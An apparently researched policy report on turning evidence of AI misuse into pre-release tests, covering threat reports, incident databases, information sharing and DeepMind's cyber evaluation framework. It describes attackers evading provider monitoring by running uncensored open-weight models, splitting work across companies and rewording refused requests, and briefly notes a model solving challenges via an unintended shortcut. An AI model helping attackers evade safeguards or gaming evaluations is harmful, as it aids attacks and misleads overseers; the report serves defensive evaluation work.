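| Crude | 900 | 450 | 5 |
| Skilled | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Skilled share | 10% | 1.1% | 50% |

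A tester inside the company who works from all the detected cases would prepare for too few skilled attackers. An outsider who took the published cases as a representative sample would think that half of all misusers were skilled. Like the tester, the outsider would see only the five skilled attackers who were caught, and the other 95 may work quite differently.

### Models that nobody monitors

If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer receives no traffic in which to detect them. CopyCop, a Russian influence network, set up more than 300 websites in 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future judges that the network very likely runs uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models on its own servers instead of paying for a commercial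 service.

In May 2024, The Next Web (2024) reported that Recorded Future's analysts believed the CopyCop network used OpenAI's technology. If both assessments are right, the operators moved their activity to where a provider could no longer see it.

Outsiders learned about the Llama models mainly because the operators were careless. One fake news story ended with the model's note about how it had rewritten the text. Another gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Investigators also found a login page for privately hosted models at a web address linked to John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites. Dougan talked about an uncensored Llama model at a public event, and a television interview showed his script for running models locally. Recorded Future thinks that uncensored models may follow instructions less reliably, which would make slips like these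 more likely. A more careful operator with a better model might not leave such traces.

This evidence is also less useful to a tester than a provider's logs, because it includes finished articles but not the full series of prompts, the failed attempts or the amount of human editing. But according to Recorded Future, CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories three and four on the Breakout Scale, higher than most operations that OpenAI tracks. Someone who designed tests only from AI companies' reports could miss one of the more effective Russian networks.

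### Work split between companies

When attackers use several companies' models, each company sees only part of the operation. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the adversaries OpenAI had found typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out the plan with other models. One Russian operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. OpenAI said then that it was increasingly disrupting people who appeared to work this way. Anthropic later found a fake-news producer in Bangladesh who had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts. Claude can't generate images, so the prompts probably went to another company's model. If each company wrote a test from its own logs, neither test would cover the whole operation.

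A provider may also be unable to see what a user does after its model refuses a request. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, and OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model. The user's reports also mentioned locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Without the second request, OpenAI's records would have shown only a successful refusal.

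### What other sources add

Journalists can find cases that no AI company sees. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), written by a team half of whom worked at Google DeepMind, analysed 191 cases of misuse from media coverage between January 2023 and March 2024. It distinguishes tactics that exploit what a model can do, such as imitating a person's voice, from attacks on the AI system itself, such as corrupting its training data. Nearly nine in ten cases were of the first kind, and most required little technical skill. The most common goals were manipulating opinion (27%), making a profit (21%) and fraud (18%). Cyberattacks made up 1.2%.

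That last figure reflects news coverage more than it reflects what hackers do. Marchal and colleagues warn that the media favour sensational incidents, and that their data may underrepresent covert uses such as disguising malicious code. Company data suggest they were right to worry. Of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 65% (more than 500) had used Claude to disguise files or code, which reporters would rarely hear about. This dataset covers a later period and only cyber misuse, so it can't show the true share of misuse that involves cyberattacks either.

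The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents as of March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). These incidents include accidents as well as misuse. The database relies heavily on media reports and public submissions, which favours visible or newsworthy incidents, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) points out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations.

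Slow harms are especially hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and notes that problems such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event that anyone can report. Changes in the number of reported incidents are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that public attention to AI increases reporting, but that individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine.

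A collection's sources can largely determine what it seems to show. The corpus in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) has 6,639 labelled incidents, of which 6,297 come from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from a news-based collection of harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. The ratio of about 18 to 1 reflects what those databases collect, so it isn't evidence that deepfakes are rare.

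Combining sources can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) is an entry in an incident monitor that relies on news coverage. Its AI-generated summary of the CopyCop case closely matches Recorded Future's findings. Treating the original investigation, a news story about it and the OECD entry as three sources would probably mean counting one investigation three times.

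*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) suggests using the AI Incident Database to verify that a particular incident happened, but not to estimate how common such incidents are. The paper describes inclusion as "curation-driven rather than incidence-driven", meaning that the number of entries depends on what the curators add.

To track trends, the same paper uses complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which in 2022 began flagging cases that involve synthetic media. These complaints have increased, but the paper doesn't attribute all losses from business email fraud to deepfakes. Police records include the victim's account of the loss, which AI companies usually lack. When OpenAI investigated a fake dating agency in Cambodia, its main evidence of how much the scammers took was what they typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not verify. But police records depend on victims realising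 that a crime took place, reporting it and recognising that AI was involved. A well-written message gives little clue to whether a model wrote it. Police records are also unlikely to capture propaganda, because people who believe a fake news story have no reason to report it.

Criminal forums and leaked chat logs, which Goldstein and Sastry mention as sources for journalists, could reveal the use of open-weight models. But people on forums often have something to sell, so their claims about what a tool can do may be advertising. Buyers can also be wrong about which model they are using. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude while secretly sending its customers' requests to a different model. An investigator who read those customers' posts could easily attribute the other model's output to Claude.

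### What a missing case can tell a tester

If the evidence for a documented case is sound, at least one attacker has used the method, even if the case is unusual. A method's absence from threat reports is much harder to interpret, and its value as evidence depends on how often that kind of misuse is detected.

Suppose that 20 attackers use the same method and that the company catches each one independently, at the invented rates from the worked example. If the attackers are crude, the chance that the company catches none of them is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so it can be fairly sure that a crude method missing from its records is not in wide use. If they are skilled, the chance of catching none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a method missing from the records could still have 20 users. The public would be less likely than the company to learn of the method, because the company might not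 publish the cases it catches.

Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and in that case somebody was using a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, and they may well explain why it found no attacks. But Anthropic's records could look the same if a few skilled attackers had used these models and hidden it well.

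## How governments and rival companies share what they know

An attacker who is missing from one company's records may be well known to another company or a government. AI companies have records of conversations with their models but rarely see the damage that follows. Police have victims' accounts, seized devices and sometimes a suspect. Intelligence agencies may know which ministry ordered an attack and what it wants next, though they keep most of that secret. A test writer could use all of this evidence but usually has only a small part of it.

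### From one company to a rival's test

A hypothetical group uses Company A's model to prepare an attack on a water utility. An investigator at Company A discovers that the group splits the work into innocent-looking tasks and rewords any request that the model refuses. Company B, a competitor, is about to test a new model, and its test writer would like to know the order of the tasks and how Company A's model responded to each one.

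Privacy law is an early obstacle, because the conversations contain the names and stolen emails of people at the utility. Under European data protection law, Company A needs a legal basis for passing on records that identify people, and must limit them to what the purpose requires. It will probably send a summary without the names. The test writer loses little as long as the summary keeps the order of the tasks and the refusals.

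Competition law is a harder obstacle, because company lawyers worry about any cooperation with a rival. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), employees of leading developers often cite this worry as a central reason they don't collaborate more. US antitrust authorities can review a plan in advance, but this often takes months. In late 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had given companies some reassurance.

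Even if the lawyers agree, Company A's summary is still an admission that its model helped the attackers, and a victim or a regulator might use it against the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

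Meanwhile, an intelligence agency may have identified the group and learned which utilities it plans to attack next. The agency can't tell Company B's test writer, who has no security clearance.

Company B might receive only a list of accounts and network addresses. Just Security cites a think tank's list of what companies could usefully share to stop rivals copying their models: account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that lets two companies check whether they received the same text without showing it to each other. These items would help Company B find and ban the group, but only the behavioural patterns are much use for writing a test, and they take the most work to describe.

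### What the existing channels carry

The most formal channel between companies is an agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The six members now are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories of information that the agreement covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in the models, including ways past their safeguards.
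- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate the models, including information about who might be responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The agreement limits members to nine uses of the information they receive. One is model evaluations, which the Forum says include both automated benchmarks and red-teaming. A member can therefore build a test from a competitor's evidence without breaking the agreement.

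In a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reports that it used its information-sharing agreement to develop evaluation datasets on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends. This is an unusually clear statement that shared information contributed to tests, but the Forum does not name any incident behind the datasets or say whether its members run them before releasing a model.

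The agreement has a large gap, since it probably doesn't cover cases like the dating-app network in Anthropic's September report. The studio behind the network did not break into or manipulate a model in any obvious way, and the ability to write flirtatious messages is not a capability that threatens society. None of the Forum's examples involves fraud or influence operations. The examples may not be exhaustive, but companies probably have to share evidence about scams some other way. The Forum defends its narrow scope by saying that it brings together the teams that work on the same risks and spares them irrelevant information. This makes sense for biological weapons. But scammers also spread their work over several companies' models, so the case for pooling evidence about fraud seems at least as strong.

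Many developers are outside the agreement. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI is not a member of the Forum, and neither is any startup or smaller company. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

Companies can also refer cases directly to one another, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they do. A referral mainly helps the recipient find the same attacker on its own service. It could also help a test writer, but only if someone passed it on with enough detail to reconstruct the attacker's method. The threat reports described above don't identify a test that resulted from a referral.

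In joint testing with governments, the company provides a model as well as information. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary arrangements. In September 2025 OpenAI described work with both on its products. CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which together could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to. The UK institute had looked for ways past OpenAI's biological safeguards, with access to non-public details of how they worked. OpenAI mainly received a list of weaknesses to fix. Government testers can also contribute evidence that companies lack, such as the UK institute's fraud conversations that police had checked.

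Competitors sometimes test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025, but only with models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may prevent such tests on unreleased models. Another plausible reason is that few companies would want a competitor to examine an unannounced product.

In the United States, several newer bodies are meant to spread information more widely. The government's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre that would pass "AI-security threat information and intelligence" to critical infrastructure, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In February 2026 the centre was still in development and the official in charge knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July the White House announced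 a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In August an industry alliance linked to the chipmaker Nvidia proposed its own exchange for AI security findings, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026).

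These bodies could protect a lot of computers without helping test writers much. A water company can learn what to patch from a vulnerability notice, but the notice doesn't describe who is likely to attack or at which stage they would ask a model for help.

### Secret intelligence as a source for tests

Secret intelligence may be the best real-world evidence for some harms. Companies have thousands of hacking cases, but very few of people trying to make biological weapons. Intelligence agencies may know which materials a foreign programme has tried to buy, or where its scientists are stuck. A test writer could use this information to check which steps in making a weapon are real bottlenecks.

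Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that the United States has no standing two-way channel for sharing such information with AI companies. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" to fill the gap. Companies would contribute suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and findings about their models' abilities, but not identifiable user logs. Government analysts would combine this with intelligence, and the centre would run classified evaluations of frontier models. Hersman wants the centre to start with biology.

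Security clearances are slow to obtain and open only to US citizens, so most AI company staff could never see the underlying intelligence. Hersman suggests a small core of cleared experts, occasional briefings for others, and "tear line" reports, which leave out the most sensitive material so that people with lower clearance can read the rest. A tear-line report might omit how the intelligence was gathered but still include enough to choose a topic for a test, such as the fact that a group struggles to keep a culture alive.

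Export-control rules for weapons are another obstacle. Companies that pass on controlled technical findings risk civil penalties and even criminal liability, and Hersman thinks they are often safer keeping quiet. A formal centre could define who may receive which findings, but she accepts that the rules themselves may need to change.

The nuclear field offers a small precedent. In August 2025 Anthropic described its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency prepared a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers, who used it to build a classifier that they tested on artificial conversations. This let the government share a usable summary of what it knew while keeping the underlying knowledge secret. However, the list drew on expertise about weapons, and Anthropic did not present it as intelligence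 about a particular attacker.

If a test is based on classified intelligence that is wrong, the people who could notice the error may not be allowed to see the intelligence. Hersman's proposal would give companies a share in governing the centre, which might help. Outside researchers also can't judge a model's pass mark when the scenario is secret. This problem seems unavoidable, and is a reason to use secret tests alongside public ones.

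### Reporting an incident and changing a test

Laws increasingly require companies to report serious incidents, but a company can file a complete report on time and still run exactly the same tests on its next model. The Forum describes incident reporting as mostly one-way, from industry to an authority, and warns that an authority that can receive reports may not have the capacity to act on them.

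The EU comes closest to connecting incident reports with model evaluations. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories commit to gathering evidence about each systemic risk from sources beyond the model itself. Suitable methods listed in the Code include reviewing past incidents and incident databases, reviewing literature, and interviewing experts. However, the Code does not require a particular incident to lead to a particular test.

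Signatories must also send a first report of a serious incident to the EU's AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. If new events seriously undermine a signatory's reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable, it must update the model report it gave the AI Office. An incident could therefore force a company to reconsider its assessment, though the company would still choose how to test. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Ordinary fraud is not automatically included.

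California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and summaries of those assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law does not prescribe the tests or require developers to base them on past misuse. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, so few, if any, of the cases in the published threat reports appear to qualify for reporting.

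The main US guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), is voluntary. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI, released the second public draft in January 2025. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), accepted comments until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

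Federal policy changed quickly in the summer of 2026, but it created no duty of this kind. Just Security describes an executive order that called for a voluntary 30-day government review before the release of new frontier models. Hersman describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June that gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies, including for sharing threat intelligence and joint red-teaming. These measures could give government testers both the models and evidence of misuse, but the people involved would still decide whether to use a past case in designing a test.

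OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to run pre-deployment evaluations. It also proposes using lessons from cybersecurity incidents to improve alignment, monitoring, security and incident response. It does not include evaluations among those uses, although they would be an obvious one.

### When a realistic test is a crime

The law sometimes forbids testing a model for a kind of misuse even when there is plenty of evidence that it happens. Since at least 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, has documented offenders using AI to create abuse images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) reports that the charity identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the percentage increase it gives implies that there were 13 the year before.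 Offenders also adapt ordinary image models by training them on abuse material or on pictures of a specific child, then sell the results.

The natural way to evaluate the safeguard is to try to make a model produce such an image, but a tester who succeeds has created illegal material. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the law blocked companies from running these tests or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not identify when their safeguards failed. He was presenting changes that extended a planned exemption to also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children.

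Parliament passed the exemption as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Under section 111, the government may make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences. A tester may investigate whether somebody has built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used for that purpose. The government can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the testers would include technology companies and child safety charities and could check models before release.

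The government has had the power to create a defence since 29 June 2026, but it does not appear to have made any regulations under that power. Until it does, and a developer is authorised under them, a developer that runs a realistic test takes the same legal risk as before.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to generate abuse images, although this part is not yet in force. The testing exemption can cover that offence too. Testers may need this because learning what offenders can do may require examining the models they trade.

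Section 111 does not require developers to test. The BBC reported that some campaigners thought the plan did not go far enough. There are good reasons to limit who takes part, since each successful test produces material that could leak and that someone may have to look at. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), an expert group is meant to guard against leaks and support researchers' wellbeing.

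### How widely to share

Wider sharing would help companies estimate how much misuse they miss. If outsiders tell a company about the cases they know of, it can check how many it had also caught. A company and a government agency could match cases this way without exchanging full conversations.

Shared evidence would also help smaller developers, who have fewer investigators and less traffic to learn from. And it could reveal schemes that no company can see by itself, like the operations in which attackers planned with ChatGPT and carried out the work with another model.

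Sharing also carries serious risks. A shared collection of successful attacks would be very valuable to attackers, and one group has already broken into a vendor's evaluation environment in search of access to an unreleased model. If every company builds its tests from the same collection, they may all overlook the same attackers. The Forum warns that large numbers of poorly explained reports can bury the useful ones.

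Companies have reason to worry about what governments will do with the information they share. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over what the company called a narrow way to bypass their safeguards. Hersman proposes firewalls to stop officials from using shared threat data to punish companies. This would encourage candour, but it could also shield a company that had ignored a known danger. A reasonable compromise might stop regulators from using the shared data against a company but let them investigate the same failure with evidence they obtain elsewhere.

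The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, would give AI developers a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate on specified security risks. Senator Schiff's office argues in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) that legal uncertainty discourages joint work on threat assessments, testing and safeguards. To use the defence, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to address a covered risk. Covered risks include weapons, serious threats to infrastructure and certain misuse by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The defence would probably not cover cooperation against purely criminal romance scams.

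The bill would also protect agreements to delay a model's release. This provision is the hardest to defend, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can harm customers, whatever their motives. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before such a delay, and the department could ask a court to stop it. Sharing a description of an attack threatens competition much less, so Congress could protect that even if it rejected coordinated delays.

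It is hard to tell how much antitrust law holds back sharing, because much of the testimony comes from companies that would benefit from an exemption. The Just Security article is also by supporters of the bill, who contributed to it through their institute. It cites testimony from the Forum's director that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models, although they had a strong shared interest in stopping it. But the same members have shared methods of bypassing safeguards under existing law, so some useful sharing is clearly possible already. The article also acknowledges that rivalry between companies may limit the rest.

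Governments could give companies better feedback without changing competition law. Stephanie Crowe, who heads the Australian Cyber Security Centre, acknowledges in GovCIO Media's *Public private threat sharing could give defenders an edge* that organisations sometimes share information with a government and never learn what it was used for. Her agency has worked on telling them. If a company learned that its case had become a test, it could check whether the test writer had understood the case correctly.

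## Cyberattacks: from recorded attack chains to capability tests

Google avoids many of these obstacles to sharing because it both investigates attackers and builds models. Its Threat Intelligence Group tracks hackers, its subsidiary Mandiant helps organisations recover from break-ins, and Google DeepMind develops and tests the Gemini models. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers published a method for using the investigators' records to decide what a cyber capability evaluation should test.

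In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out that advanced attacks take a lot of time and expertise. Finding a single unknown flaw can take an expert months, so usually only well-resourced groups try. If a model makes a difficult stage much easier, more people can attack, and existing attackers can do so more often. The researchers therefore want to measure how far a model reduces the resources an attack requires. They compare this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods, except that their basket contains typical attacks.

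### Choosing the attacks

To assemble their set of attack chains, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Many of the examples they give are mundane, such as reading up on a publicly reported flaw, inventing a company profile or finding the sensitive documents among many files. The attempts appear to come from Google's records of how known state-linked hacking groups in more than 20 countries used Gemini. If so, ordinary criminals and groups that Google had not identified are underrepresented.

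The researchers combined these records with Mandiant's data on real break-ins and a think tank's database of significant cyber incidents. They favoured attacks that were common, that did serious damage and that AI seemed likely to make easier. They ended up with seven:

- phishing, which uses deceptive messages
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network with traffic
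- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications between two parties
- SQL injection, which abuses a web application's access to its database
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit

Several of the attack chains the researchers list are only parts of a chain. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make this objection about phishing in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, since phishing usually only gets an attacker in. They started from the list but rewrote it with cybersecurity experts, adding fuller scenarios such as ransomware and the sabotage of industrial equipment.

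### Finding the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues then divided attacks into seven stages, using a standard scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and looked for the stages that cost attackers the most. They drew a first list of candidates from Mandiant's data. To check it, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating thirteen famous attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds espionage campaign.

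For each stage, the experts estimated the days of labour and any direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need without AI tools, and stated their confidence. Two experts estimated the costs of seven of the attacks, and one expert estimated the costs of the other six. Every estimate then went to a colleague for comment. The researchers converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

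| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation | Builds or adapts tools | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the captured computers | 3 | 6.4% |
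| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |

These shares indicate where AI could save an attacker the most time. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, divided as in the table. A model that halves the time needed to build tools saves about 18 days, but halving installation time saves less than two. A tester with a limited budget should therefore test tool building first.

However, thirteen attacks is a small sample, and removing SolarWinds alone lowers the average cost of the last stage from $525,000 to $16,500. The estimates also assume that the attacker is a Google specialist. A stage that takes a specialist two days may have a low cost in the table but be impossible for a novice, who would gain far more from help with it. The estimates are therefore more useful for judging how much AI could speed up capable attackers than whether it could create new ones.

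The 12,000 records show where attackers tried to use AI, whereas the cost figures come from expert opinion about attacks that, with one exception, happened before ChatGPT existed. For measuring uplift, the survey is an attempt to estimate H, what people can do without the model.

### Fifty challenges and a score

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for tests of the resource-intensive stages of an attack. They took 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a testing company since renamed Irregular. In each challenge, the model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden piece of text, called the "flag". Some challenges involve finding and using a flaw in one machine, others staying hidden from security software, and others working through a small network. Because the library was private, the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

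The real cases therefore influenced which existing tests the researchers picked. The paper does not describe anyone rebuilding an incident from Google's files as a challenge. The source does state a connection between the cases and the tests, but it is looser than the phrase "grounded in real-world data" in Google DeepMind's announcement (2025) might suggest.

The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could run up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: 2 of 2 at the most basic level, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It often made simple syntax errors in commands, fell back on generic strategies, or kept trying small variations of something that had already failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. This was reasonable for a model of early 2025, but it has no bearing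 on today's models.

The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in gathering information and 6.25% in exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues took this as a sign that existing evaluations paid too much attention to exploiting flaws and too little to evasion. They may be right, but the samples are small. The percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to 11 of 50. If those are the real counts, one more success would have doubled the score for exploiting flaws.

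The framework's last step is a "cost differential score", meant to combine the results into a measure of how much a model could cut costs across the whole basket. Ideally a tester would measure how long each stage takes with and without the model, how reliably the model does it, how much skill the user still needs, and whether the model can repeat the work against many targets. The published results consist only of solve rates and a chart of the stages where costs might fall. Solve rates don't convert easily into savings, so a model that solves 30% of malware challenges has not necessarily made malware 30% cheaper.

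### What later Gemini reports kept

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) shows that the method became part of the company's testing before release. The framework of Rodriguez and colleagues motivated its main cyber test, the "key skills" benchmark. DeepMind states that it used real-world threat intelligence and experts' advice to choose a representative set of attacks, then worked out which skills an attacker would need to carry them out: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and operational security. The report thus explicitly links a pre-deployment evaluation to evidence from real attacks, though not to a particular incident.

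DeepMind also uses the test to help decide whether a model has reached its critical capability level for cyberattacks. At that level, a model would help with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm if nothing were done to reduce the risk. A lower alert threshold indicates that a model may be getting close. Cybersecurity experts review the test results before making the decision.

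The first version of the benchmark also had 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and is probably the same set. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It solved two of those using an unintended shortcut, but DeepMind's experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved them without one. Google then retired its other cyber tests, which added little to this benchmark's results.

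These results are not directly comparable with the single hard challenge that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved in March, because the test conditions were different. Gemini 3 Pro could search the web and had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and it needed only one success to solve it. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Counting a single success is a sensible way to measure capability, because a patient attacker can also keep trying, but it makes a model look much more reliable than it is.

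DeepMind had expected models to outgrow the first version and prepared a second with the same outside company. The second version's 13 challenges simulate whole attacks, in which the model has to combine separate skills over several stages, and cover all seven attack chains in the framework. Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold on the separate skills, but it solved none of these challenges from start to finish. Largely for that reason, DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

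Gemini 3.1 Pro was also above the alert threshold but below the critical level, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas. For the current generation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still sets out cyber threat models before assessing the model against the critical level, and it adds separate tests of the cyber safeguards. Raluca Ada Popa, who co-wrote the 2025 framework, also co-wrote Google's post about the new model's safety (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). The similar structure and shared author suggest but do not confirm that Google still works in roughly this way, and the attack chains and cost estimates behind the results may have changed.

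### Common techniques and dangerous ones

Rodriguez and colleagues considered severity when they chose their seven attacks, but within each stage they gave more weight to the techniques that attackers used more often.

A test that weights techniques by frequency would give most of its points to activities that barely distinguish high-risk accounts from low-risk ones. In Anthropic's dataset of banned accounts, lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high-risk account, yet Guru and colleagues found that it made up only 0.7% of all recorded activity. By contrast, 84.4% of the accounts used Claude to evade defences, and the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts did so about equally often. Weighting by frequency still has advantages, because common techniques affect the most victims and counting them requires less guesswork than estimating harm.

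The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose Model A solves 80% of tool-building tasks and 10% of lateral-movement tasks, while Model B solves 50% and 60%. In Anthropic's data, 574 accounts used Claude to develop tools and 54 used it for lateral movement, so weighting by number of accounts gives weights of 91% and 9%. Model A then scores 74% and Model B 51%. Now suppose the weights reflect severity instead, and a panel of experts considers lateral movement four times as important as building tools. The weights become 20% and 80%, and Model A scores 24% and Model B 58%.

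| Weights for tools and lateral movement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| By frequency (91% and 9%) | 74 | 51 |
| By severity (20% and 80%) | 24 | 58 |

By frequency, Model A looks much more dangerous. By severity, Model B does. The models and their abilities are the same in both rows.

One compromise is to multiply frequency by severity, so that a technique's weight reflects the total harm it does. Model B then ranks higher only if a case of lateral movement is more than about 6.4 times as harmful as a case of tool building. Nobody has measured that ratio. It can't be derived from Anthropic's risk scores because they don't measure damage, so an attack that scores 60 isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one that scores 30.

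A more basic problem is that a weighted average lets strength at one stage make up for weakness at another, which often isn't possible in a real attack. If an attacker relies on the model for both tasks and the outcomes are independent, Model A succeeds at both 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1) and Model B 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6), so Model B is more dangerous whatever the weights. But an attacker who already knows how to move through a network and only wants better tools would prefer Model A. The ranking depends on the threat model, so no single set of weights ranks the models correctly for both attackers. This is also a good reason to include complete attacks in a test, as DeepMind did in the second version of its benchmark.

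Frequencies also describe past attacks, and attackers mostly use a model for what it does well. Lateral movement may therefore be rare in the records partly because earlier models were bad at it. If the next model is good at it, a total score that gives lateral movement a weight of 9% will barely change, even though a pre-release evaluation should catch that improvement. This makes frequency more useful for deciding which tests to write first than for calculating a total, and evaluators should report the dangerous stages separately, each with its own threshold.

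### Tests that resemble known crimes

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, techniques, stages and likely impact, and to use them as test cases. Some current tests closely resemble crimes that investigators have documented. Anthropic has a suite of ransomware and data theft tasks that the model carries out in a sandbox. OpenAI tests models on recently disclosed security flaws.

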